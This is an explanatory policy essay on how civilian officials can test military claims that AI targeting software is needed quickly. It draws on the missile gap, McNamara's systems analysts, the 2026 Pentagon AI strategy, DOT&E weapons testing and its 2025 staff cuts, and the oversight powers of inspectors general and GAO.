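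Both cases are good evidence against requiring a person to approve every shot. They help explain why the directive exempts weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. They don't support the colonel's argument much, since a gun that searches for armored vehicles isn't defending anyone against a missile that will arrive in seconds. The argument from speed is even weaker for attacks on buildings, because a person usually has time to decide.

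Even in missile defense, the argument for automatic mode depends on how often fast threats appear. The Defense Science Board counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles in the 2003 campaign, and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill somebody. Commanders could have kept the batteries in manual mode and switched to automatic when intelligence warned of a missile attack, though people on the ground would have died if the warning came late.

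Deciding when to let a weapon fire without approval is also a form of human control, and often a better one than having a soldier press a button to approve each shot. A commander who limits a weapon to one stretch of sea for 20 minutes, after checking that no friendly ships are there, has exercised more judgment than a soldier who approves 688 alerts in an hour. If the colonel argues that the gun must fire without approval, the assistant secretary can ask who would set its limits of time and place, what that person would know, and whether the gun has ever exceeded those limits in a test.

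## How can a civilian check a claim that the military needs an AI system now?

The colonel's last argument is that the Army must order the software this quarter because a rival will have the same capability within a year. This sounds like one fact about an enemy, but the conclusion depends on four statements:

- The rival has the capability or soon will. This is a question for intelligence staffs, who should say what they have seen and what they are inferring.
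- The capability matters in war. If netting and cheap decoys defeat such software, the rival's version may not change much.
- This system answers it. Spotting the rival's tanks faster doesn't stop the rival from spotting American ones. Better camouflage might.
- Delay would do more harm than error.

If the assistant secretary gives each statement an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. Buying the software could still be sensible, just as it is sensible to insure a house that probably won't burn down. But the colonel has offered evidence for at most the first statement.

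A rough calculation helps with the fourth. Suppose war with the rival breaks out in the next six months. A working version of the software would save 200 soldiers, and a faulty one would kill 300 people before anyone withdrew it. If there is a 50 percent chance that the software is ready, sending it now would, on average, save 100 lives and kill 150 people. The Army would do better to spend the six months testing, even if that means fighting without the software. Sending it now is better only if the chance that it is ready is above 60 percent.

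The likelihood of war doesn't affect this comparison, because a likelier war raises the expected harm from a missing system and a faulty one in the same proportion. News that the enemy is catching up can therefore make the decision more important without helping a civilian tell which choice is safer. The Army also has options between buying and waiting, such as ordering a small batch, or only the parts that take longest to make, and keeping the right to cancel if the trials go badly.

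### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviets tested one in August 1957, and in October used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have up to 10 prototype missiles ready for use by mid-1959. In August 1958 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962.

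The larger estimates were based on what Soviet industry could build, and nobody had seen the missiles. U-2 spy planes found no large deployments, but they had photographed only part of the country, and Air Force officers argued that the missiles were in the rest. In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, with more satellite film, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50, but the Soviets probably had four.

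Several people and organizations gained from the high estimates. The Air Force wanted money for its bombers and ICBMs, and it estimated more Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did, which competed with it for funds. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, got some of his alarming figures from an executive at Convair, the company that built the Atlas ICBM. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained too, since his boasts about missile production made a small force look large.

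None of this proves that anyone lied. The Army and Navy had their own reasons to prefer low numbers, and their estimates happened to be closer to the truth. An official can't ignore every interested party, because there would be nobody left to ask. An official learns more by finding out whether a number is a count or a guess at capacity, and what evidence would show that it was wrong. Photographs that showed nothing could not refute the Air Force's argument about unphotographed areas until they covered most of the country.

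A program can easily continue after the claim that helped start it has been disproved. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. There were other arguments for Minuteman, such as its ability to survive a surprise attack.

### McNamara's analysts

McNamara wanted to compare programs without relying on the services' own briefings, so he hired economists, several from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had worked mainly for the Air Force. Alain Enthoven came to lead an office of systems analysis. Its staff stated an objective, listed the weapons from any service that could achieve it, estimated each one's lifetime cost and effectiveness, and then asked what the next billion dollars would add.

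In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith give an example from nuclear planning. They estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy 76 percent of Soviet industry and 800 would destroy 77 percent. If the goal was to destroy industry, the second 400 added almost nothing, no matter how many targets remained on the Air Force's list.

The analysts also tested claims about the enemy with simple arithmetic. NATO planners believed they faced 175 Soviet divisions. The US Army had about a million soldiers and 16 divisions, or more than 60,000 soldiers per division, including support troops. The Soviet army had perhaps two million soldiers, or only about 11,000 per division. The analysts concluded that many Soviet divisions were small or existed largely on paper, and that NATO was much closer to parity than its generals had assumed.

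Analysts like these could ask what else, such as more drones or ammunition, would destroy as much enemy armor for the price of the colonel's software. The analysts would then choose the alternatives to compare with the software, instead of the colonel.

Many officers thought the numbers were replacing military judgment. General Thomas White, a retired Air Force chief of staff, complained in 1963 about "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" defense intellectuals. Enthoven reportedly told one general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. That was a fair reply because nobody had experience of fighting a nuclear war, but officers did have experience of landing planes on ships. To save money, McNamara made the Air Force and Navy share one fighter design, the F-111, and overruled the officers who preferred a different company's version. The Navy's model proved too heavy for aircraft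 carriers, and Congress stopped funding it in 1968.

Critics also blame McNamara's faith in numbers for the Vietnam War, in which American commanders counted enemy dead to show progress. The analysts deserve only part of that blame. Military units produced the counts, and Enthoven's office argued that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore control its own losses. When officers know that the secretary wants a high number, the secretary can't treat the number they send as an independent check on their briefings.

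The office's successor, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, still compares programs for the secretary. In January 2026 Hegseth told it to review the funding of military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI.

### Hegseth's case for speed

That order is in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a six-page memo that Hegseth signed on January 9. The memo describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and starts seven projects. They range from AI agents that help plan campaigns and carry out strikes to chatbots for three million staff. Each project had six months to give its users a first demonstration. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.

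Hegseth's main argument is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system does what people intend. The memo doesn't define the word, so "imperfect alignment" could mean a chatbot that ignores half of a request or a drone that picks the wrong target. Hegseth applies the fourth statement to all military AI, and because he is the secretary, an assistant secretary can't simply reject it.

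Under Secretary Emil Michael argues that the Pentagon has long used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. There is a good case for his position. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) explains its premise, that whichever side learns and deploys fastest will win. Developers can improve software after soldiers start using it, and combat exposed faults in the Patriot missile system that its trials had missed.

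Officials' incentives are lopsided too. An official who approves a faulty system may face an inquiry, but hardly anyone investigates an official whose delay left soldiers without a good one, so a secretary might have to push hard for speed to get balanced decisions. Some delays also don't improve safety. The memo requires anyone who refuses the CDAO's request for data to justify the refusal within seven days, which could help testers as much as developers.

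Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that Hegseth's department measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by how reliable the technology is. This is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of AI's effect on missions. But future funding will depend mainly on those measures and on usage figures, so program managers have a strong reason to report good numbers, much as commanders in Vietnam did. Outsiders may struggle to check the numbers. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Trump had the CDAO's office rebranded as the Super Intelligence Office in November, and that experts have urged it to publish the kind of information it used to supply.

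More seriously, the memo compares two risks without estimating either. Hegseth's rule is probably right for software that drafts routine letters, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. For a weapon, whether the rule is right depends on how likely the system is to be ready, and estimating that requires testing. A 30-day deadline for each new model leaves little time to repeat earlier tests.

Hegseth's position on testing is unclear. He wants to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes test and evaluation, which could mean making tests easier to run. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees testing as an obstacle. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he had already cut the office's staff.

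Learning from a system's use also requires someone to monitor it. GAO surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects for its October 2026 report. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Fielding an unmonitored system early exposes soldiers to its faults without teaching developers much.

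In 1961, evidence that the Soviets were behind disproved the claim of a missile gap. Similar evidence about a rival today wouldn't count against the memo's claim, because Hegseth already says that the United States is ahead and must build on its lead. His position is consistent, since a country can lose a lead. But a civilian should ask what finding about the rival would make six months of testing acceptable. If no finding would, the argument for speed doesn't depend on the rival.

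### What satellite pictures can show

In 1960 only governments had satellite pictures of Soviet missile sites. Private researchers can now use satellite images to check some claims about a rival's AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, report in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

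Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) sets out the evidence building by building. AI chips need a lot of cooling, so the analysts look for cooling towers. Colored smears over the fans show that they are turning, and water vapor or parked cars can also suggest that a building is in use. The analysts estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. They then estimate its computing capacity from that power, company statements and the chips Huawei could have installed. They put the capacity at about 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, by August 2026 and expect it to reach about 141,000 in early 2028.

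This is strong evidence against any claim that China has overtaken the United States in giant data centers, but weaker evidence about the two countries' total computing power, because it compares only two sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. But China also uses foreign chips remotely, which photographs of Inner Mongolia would not show. That access is equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). A million H100s is about 12 times Horinger's capacity.

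Satellite pictures show even less about military use. Unlike a missile launcher, which has one purpose, Horinger probably serves many kinds of customers, and its fans look the same whether the chips are running a shopping app or a war game. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme requiring providers to identify the people using their chips.

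Even a full customer list might not help the assistant secretary, because software that spots tanks can run on a small computer inside a drone. A captured drone or footage from the rival's exercises would be better evidence. Even a real lead in computing doesn't guarantee an advantage in battle, and participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* criticized the assumption that it does.

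### The Office of Net Assessment

For more than fifty years the Pentagon had an office that compared American forces with those of other countries. The Office of Net Assessment, created in 1973 and led by Andrew Marshall until 2015, studied how their relative strengths were changing and what threats or opportunities might result. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that the office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and credits it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades in advance.

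Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment on March 13, 2025, reassigning its employees and canceling its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishes’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Republican critics had accused the office of working on projects unrelated to its mission, and Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed saving more than $20 million a year, Fox News (2025) reported. Others feared the loss of long-term thinking. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from the Singapore research school RSIS, warned that the Pentagon would become worse at analyzing Chinese strategy.

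Even the old office would have been only a partial check on claims of military necessity. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) described it as often secretive and sometimes opaque. A secret assessment can help a secretary question the services, but voters can't check the secretary's decisions against it. The office also looked decades ahead, so it would rarely have settled whether the Army should order a system this quarter. It was better suited to assessing whether targeting software would give an army a lasting advantage or one that an enemy could soon cancel with decoys.

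Hegseth restored the office in October 2025 with a lower status and a smaller budget, the Washington Post reported. But a Department of Defense (2026) list of senior officials, updated in June, still shows the director's position as disestablished and names no successor. Both could be accurate if the restored office has no director who advises the secretary personally, as Marshall did. Its analysts would then have to send their doubts about whether the military needs a system through other officials, some of whom might be claiming that it does.

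## What does an independent test office add?

The Pentagon's weapons testers have more direct access to the secretary of defense than its long-range analysts do. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, a name for both the official and the office) advises the secretary directly and also reports to Congress. If DOT&E oversees the colonel's software, the assistant secretary can read an assessment by people who neither want the software nor sell it.

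### Why Congress created it

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because members thought neither they nor the Pentagon had a clear view of how weapons performed in realistic conditions. The Senate had backed the idea 91 to 5. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) traces the vote to failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and bad test results for the Sergeant York air-defense gun.

The Army wanted the Sergeant York, a tank chassis with two 40-millimeter guns, to protect its armored units from aircraft. A radar and a computer found targets, ranked them and aimed the guns. The Army ordered it despite poor results in early trials. In 1985 crews put it through more realistic trials, and DOT&E's first director, John Krings, assessed the results. By then Soviet helicopters could fire missiles from beyond the guns' range, so the tanks would have been exposed even if the Sergeant York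 hit everything within range. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it that August, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

Operational testing matters so much because a weapon can meet its technical specifications and still be of little use in combat, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The colonel's 94 percent describes how well the software recognizes vehicles. An operational test could compare gunners with and without the software and count the tanks and tractors that each group hit.

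In 1986 Congress also gave DOT&E oversight of live-fire tests, which show how well American equipment survives enemy weapons and how much damage American weapons do. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

### What DOT&E can and can't do

The president appoints the test office's director, and the Senate confirms the choice. The law requires the president to choose "without regard to political affiliation" and makes the director independent of the under secretaries who develop and buy weapons. *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, the current director's written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes both rules. Despite these rules, the secretary can cut the office's staff and the president can dismiss the director.

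DOT&E has the most influence before a trial starts, because a service can't begin operational testing of a major program until the director approves the plan. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E approved 87 test plans and rejected one, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It was stricter than this count suggests, because its approvals commonly came with conditions. Some conditions concerned simulations that nobody had properly checked. Others concerned trials that didn't adequately cover parts of the operating environment, such as the Arctic or the tropics. The second kind of condition could catch the hypothetical weapon that its developers test only in Europe.

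A major program also can't move to full-rate production until DOT&E has reported on its tests to the secretary and Congress. *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, a CBS News report, calls this a "signoff", but DOT&E can't veto production. A negative report still meets the legal requirement, so the secretary may buy a weapon that DOT&E has called useless. This fits Feaver's view that civilians have a right to be wrong. They can ignore a bad test result, but Congress will also have that result when it votes on funding.

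The services run most of the trials themselves, through the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, and similar agencies in the Air Force and Marine Corps. These agencies are separate from the program offices that buy weapons, but they answer to the leaders of the service that wants the weapon. DOT&E approves their plans, monitors the trials and gives the assistant secretary an independent assessment, based largely on the agencies' data. In fiscal year 2025 DOT&E considered the testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations. In some of the others, testers tried a different version from the one troops received.

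DOT&E also summarizes its work in a yearly report to Congress. In the latest one, DOT&E could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and rated four of them (36 percent) fully effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. With only 11 systems, a result this low would occur by chance about one time in five, so it doesn't show that weapons are getting worse. In 10 of 28 evaluations, DOT&E couldn't reach a full verdict because early testing and early fielding hadn't produced enough data.

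### Rules for testing AI

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E issued in December, sets out the Department of Defense's procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It separates the data that developers use to train and tune a model from two sets for evaluating it. Developers and testers share one of these sets so that they measure the model in the same way. Testers keep the other secret, and it must include conditions unlike those in the training data and no examples from the other sets. For the colonel's software, the secret set might contain footage of tanks in snow at a place the contractor has never seen.

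The manual also requires testers to evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its operator. They must examine what happens when the model makes a mistake, and testing must continue after troops start using the system. If the Army followed these rules, the assistant secretary would get answers to several questions that the colonel couldn't answer in the briefing.

But the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, such as the chatbots in Hegseth's AI strategy, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. DOT&E planned to add them once methods for testing them had matured. That was reasonable in 2024, since a bad procedure can produce false confidence, but it means the manual suits a tank detector much better than an AI agent that helps plan a campaign.

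DOT&E has been open about what testers lack. Its January 2025 report found that they lacked the right facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). In March 2026 DOT&E asked for more people skilled in software integration and data analysis, and for simulated ranges for testing autonomous systems. It also planned to study which skills the recent staff cuts had removed. Its public advice on AI is easier to use than its public results, because the report's summary of test outcomes doesn't separate AI-enabled systems from the rest.

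Developmental testers, who check a system while engineers are still working on it, have similar trouble. Black-box AI components perform unpredictably in untested scenarios, according to the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026). The guidebook also says the Pentagon's measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are immature. An operational tester checking whether a gunner can catch the software's mistakes may first have to design a way to measure this.

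The CDAO writes guidance on how to test AI and works with DOT&E and others on common tools, which could help an Army program that has never tested a neural network. But the CDAO also promotes the use of AI, and it reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials DOT&E is independent of by law. If the colonel says the software scored well on the CDAO's tools, the assistant secretary should still ask what the operational testers found.

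### Software updates and fast-track purchases

DOT&E's legal powers suit a weapon like the Sergeant York, which engineers design and crews test before a factory builds it in large numbers. Software has no real equivalent of full-rate production, because copying it costs almost nothing. It also keeps changing. If a contractor updates the software every month and crews test a version in March, DOT&E's June report describes a version that is three updates old. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models, a model could reach its users before testers had agreed on a test plan.

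Amy Henninger became director on March 23, 2026. She has a doctorate in computer engineering with an emphasis on AI and previously advised the office on software, according to her official DOT&E biography, *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. Before her confirmation, she told the Senate Armed Services Committee that DOT&E should move away from its original focus on hardware. She wanted software to undergo small, repeated tests that build up evidence over a system's lifetime.

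For the colonel's software, testers could run the same secret images through each update overnight and save the slower trials with soldiers for major changes. The overnight test would catch an update that made the software stop recognizing tanks in snow, but it might miss one that changed the display and led gunners to approve alerts too quickly. Somebody would therefore have to decide which updates count as major, and a contractor in a hurry has a reason to call them all minor.

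DOT&E also wants to build diagnostics into software and use more data from contractors' own tests. That would save time but make testing somewhat less independent. A contractor's data can support an independent judgment only if testers can see every run, including the failures.

Another problem is that DOT&E oversees few fast-track purchases. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets a service build a prototype or field a system within about five years while skipping many of the usual steps. In fiscal year 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff warned GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests, though a service can also have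 good reasons to want a prototype quickly.

The law doesn't explicitly include these programs in DOT&E's mandate. DOT&E chooses what to oversee mainly by cost, military importance, and interest from Congress or the department. The colonel's software may be too cheap to qualify on cost, even though its mistakes could kill people. But the director can designate other programs for oversight, so the assistant secretary could ask Henninger to add it.

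### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military ones. He also ended all its contractor support within seven days, and allowed it to ask for contractors again only after 60 days. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in temporary charge. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review from June 2026, shows what happened to the authorized civilian posts:

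| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The same review also gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorized posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The initial cut was therefore about two-thirds or three-quarters, depending on the count. By January 2026 the cyber area had nearly recovered, but the land area, which would probably oversee the colonel's gun, had 5 posts, down from 19. Hegseth's reorganization also eliminated a directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies.

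DOT&E also replaced its deputy directors with lower-ranking staff who took on the role in addition to their other work. The previous deputies had been senior executives, with a standing similar to a two-star general's. Rank matters because a tester sometimes has to tell a general that a favorite program failed. Henninger told GAO that she was trying to turn the deputies' jobs into more senior supervisory posts.

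DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Staff cuts can't be the whole explanation, because GAO found that some programs had finished testing, some had merged and the Pentagon had canceled others. DOT&E also decided that some no longer needed oversight. That last reason is the hardest to interpret, because an understaffed office has a motive to decide that it has less to oversee.

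Even with the shorter list, each person had more work. Before the cuts, there were about 3.0 programs per civilian post. Afterward, with 173 programs and 45 posts, there were 3.8. The true increase was probably larger because these figures leave out contractors. Staff told GAO that they were covering more programs, areas outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise.

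IDA, the research institute, had supplied much of DOT&E's technical analysis and managed its raw test data. When Hegseth's order stopped that work, DOT&E's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. An independent tester who can't see the data has to rely on the service's summary, much as the assistant secretary does.

### Hegseth's case and the critics' case

Hegseth gave three reasons for the cuts in his memo: some of DOT&E's work was redundant or went beyond what the law required, it slowed the delivery of weapons, and cutting it would save more than $300 million a year. He made the larger argument in a speech that November, quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops don't have to fight without modern weapons.

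This is partly right. The services already have their own test agencies, so some duplication is likely. GAO found in 2025 that major programs were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years in 2019. Even before Hegseth took office, the Pentagon had asked for a study of ways to make testing faster and more efficient, which became the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024).

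But the memo names no program that DOT&E delayed, gives no example of duplicated work, and cites an internal study without describing its evidence. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, GAO recommended a different way to address slow testing in December 2025. It wanted the department to involve testers earlier, test repeatedly during development and collect user feedback throughout. DOT&E will find that harder with half its former posts.

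Hegseth's trade also depends on how a rushed purchase fails. If the colonel's software never finds anything, the Army has mostly wasted money. If it mistakes farmers' tractors for tanks, the risk that Hegseth accepted in acquisition becomes a risk in operations.

Critics argue that the cuts will let faulty weapons reach troops unnoticed. Robert Behler, who ran DOT&E during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to reversing congressional policy, and two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, want Hegseth to undo them.

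*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the cuts came partly because DOT&E planned to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, Trump's proposed missile shield. That would be a serious abuse if true, but outsiders can't check the claim.

### What the evidence can decide

GAO provides strong evidence that DOT&E's capacity for oversight fell, but not that weapons have become worse. It found no confirmed case of an undetected fault reaching troops because of the cuts. That is only weak support for Hegseth's case, since fewer testers would also find fewer faults, and the cuts are too recent for many of their effects to show.

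DOT&E's output since the cuts is similarly hard to interpret. It did produce its annual report, which Behler had singled out as an enormous job. But eight months of that fiscal year had passed before Hegseth signed the memo, so the report mostly describes work by the larger office. The report for fiscal year 2026 will be a fairer test of whether a smaller DOT&E can keep up with its workload.

The claimed saving of $300 million is plausible, but it would remove roughly 80 percent of DOT&E's budget of about $377 million. Cutting 96 civilian posts would save only $24 million, even if each salary were $250,000. Most of the saving would have to come from contractors and other activities, including the kind of technical help that a small staff needs most.

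The $300 million is also tiny beside the $1.5 trillion the administration requested for defense in 2027. Preventing one loss the size of the Sergeant York every six years would cover it, even without adjusting for inflation. Nobody can say whether DOT&E prevents that much waste, because the services might have caught some of the same failures themselves. Congress has required the secretary to request enough money for the director's legal duties, and Warren and Norcross argue that the department isn't complying. Congress also ordered a report on how the reorganization affected testing, but by May 2026 the department had missed the deadline.

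The claim that DOT&E's work is redundant would be easier to settle. Investigators could compare the service test agency's verdict with DOT&E's on 50 past programs. If the two nearly always agreed, and DOT&E rarely improved a test plan, Hegseth would have a good argument for a smaller office. If DOT&E often found serious faults that the service had missed or played down, its work wasn't redundant. Both sets of reports should already exist, so the comparison would need no new trials.

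DOT&E's old annual reports would supply part of that evidence, but the Pentagon removed them from public view in the summer of 2026. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a real concern for future reports, because software can connect scattered details much faster than a human analyst. But it is a poor reason to hide reports that had been public for years, since any serious adversary presumably has copies. The law also requires an unclassified version that needs no special handling. POGO found on August 17 that the files were still on the Pentagon's website but no longer linked, and posted its own copies.

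## What can inspectors general and government auditors find out?

GAO, which had already counted the posts DOT&E lost, could compare those old test verdicts, and so could the Pentagon's inspector general. Their staff read records, interview officials and check whether the evidence supports what the department says, but they don't run weapons trials. In the colonel's case, they could find out whether the 94 percent came from every trial or only from the ones that went well.

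### What each body can demand

The president appoints the Defense Department's inspector general, a civilian, with the Senate's consent. The inspector general's office audits and investigates the department from inside and reports to both the secretary and Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress alone. The president can't dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves a 15-year term.

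| | Inspector general | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a review | The inspector general, sometimes after a request from Congress or the department | Mostly Congress, through laws, committee reports and members' letters |
| Access inside the department | A legal right to the people and records the office considers necessary | A legal right to records, with weaker enforcement for intelligence activities |
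| Power to compel | Subpoenas for documents and testimony from people outside the government | Lawsuits against the department and subpoenas for some contractors' records, but none for testimony |
| Who can stop a review | The secretary, on some sensitive subjects, with notice to Congress | Nobody in the department, though officials can delay or withhold records |
| What follows a finding | Recommendations, which the department may reject | Recommendations, which the department may reject |

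The secretary can stop the inspector general's inquiries if they need information about operational plans, intelligence or other especially sensitive matters, and if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell committees of Congress, and the secretary has another 30 to give them reasons. A review of AI targeting would need information about both operational plans and intelligence, so the secretary could block it but couldn't easily keep that decision from Congress.

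GAO is more independent than an inspector general but has less leverage. If the department withholds records, the comptroller general can demand them in writing and eventually sue. In 2002, GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of an energy task force. A judge dismissed the case, and GAO didn't appeal. In 2017, Congress confirmed GAO's right to sue, but GAO still can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. A lawsuit would also take far longer than the colonel's one quarter.

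Inspectors general and government auditors can both see classified material. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, a report on how agencies buy AI, GAO (2026) reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Pentagon. Most departments have to publish an inventory of their AI, but the Pentagon doesn't have to, so outsiders have no comparable list to read.

The auditors' technical skill is harder to judge from outside. A branch that covers space, intelligence and engineering does the inspector general's main AI reviews. GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019. It has also adopted a strategy for its own use of AI and plans to review that strategy at least once a year (GAO 2026). Auditors may still need outside help to examine the inside of a neural network, but they need much less help to check a claim against the records behind it, as they did with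 Patriot's success rate.

Neither body can order the department to change anything. They publish recommendations and track them, sometimes for years. In 2022 GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up regular reviews of its AI strategy. The CDAO issued guidance in March 2024 that included a yearly review, and GAO accepted that as enough. The recommendations on the AI workforce, which needed money as well as documents, were still open in 2025.

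### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The law lets a president remove an inspector general but requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed reasons. Trump gave no such notice. Storch and seven others sued.

That September, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. But she didn't give the eight their jobs back, because Trump could have sent the notice and dismissed them again a month later. The notice requirement can embarrass a president and gives Congress time to object, but a president who complies with it can still dismiss an inspector general.

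In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. That case wasn't about inspectors general, whom a president could already remove for any reason after giving notice.

The office kept working after the dismissals. In December 2025, with an acting inspector general in charge, it published a finding that Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of planned airstrikes over the messaging app Signal from his personal phone. It also finished an evaluation of Maven that had started under Storch. This is fairly good evidence that career staff kept some independence, but outsiders can't count the inquiries that a cautious inspector general might decide not to open.

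### What the inspector general has examined

The fullest public review of AI is the inspector general's evaluation of the CDAO (2024). The inspector general set out to examine both the CDAO's policies and the AI products it bought and built, but found that basic policy documents were overdue. It limited the review to those documents and said it would consider evaluating the products later.

The CDAO's charter, for example, was due by June 1, 2022. Two years later it was still a draft, and officials told the evaluators that this had caused confusion about what the CDAO was responsible for. They attributed the delay to the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff who could publish policy. The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it supplied a missing implementation plan, and the inspector general closed that item. The charter has apparently been issued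 since then, because GAO's October 2026 report cites it.

Missing charters matter because nobody can hold an office responsible for duties it was never given. But the assistant secretary would learn nothing from this review about whether any AI product worked.

The office also found in one audit that the CDAO had failed to put several required controls on Advana, a platform that collects data from 437 systems across the department, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In September 2025 the inspector general began evaluating the use of AI to screen recruits' medical records.

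Maven is the program most relevant to targeting. The Defense Department's inspector general opened an evaluation of it without a request from Congress, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*, and worked with the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and other imagery. The evaluation was meant to judge how well the agency had built Maven into its work and fielded it to the rest of the department, according to a September 2024 memo quoted by MeriTalk.

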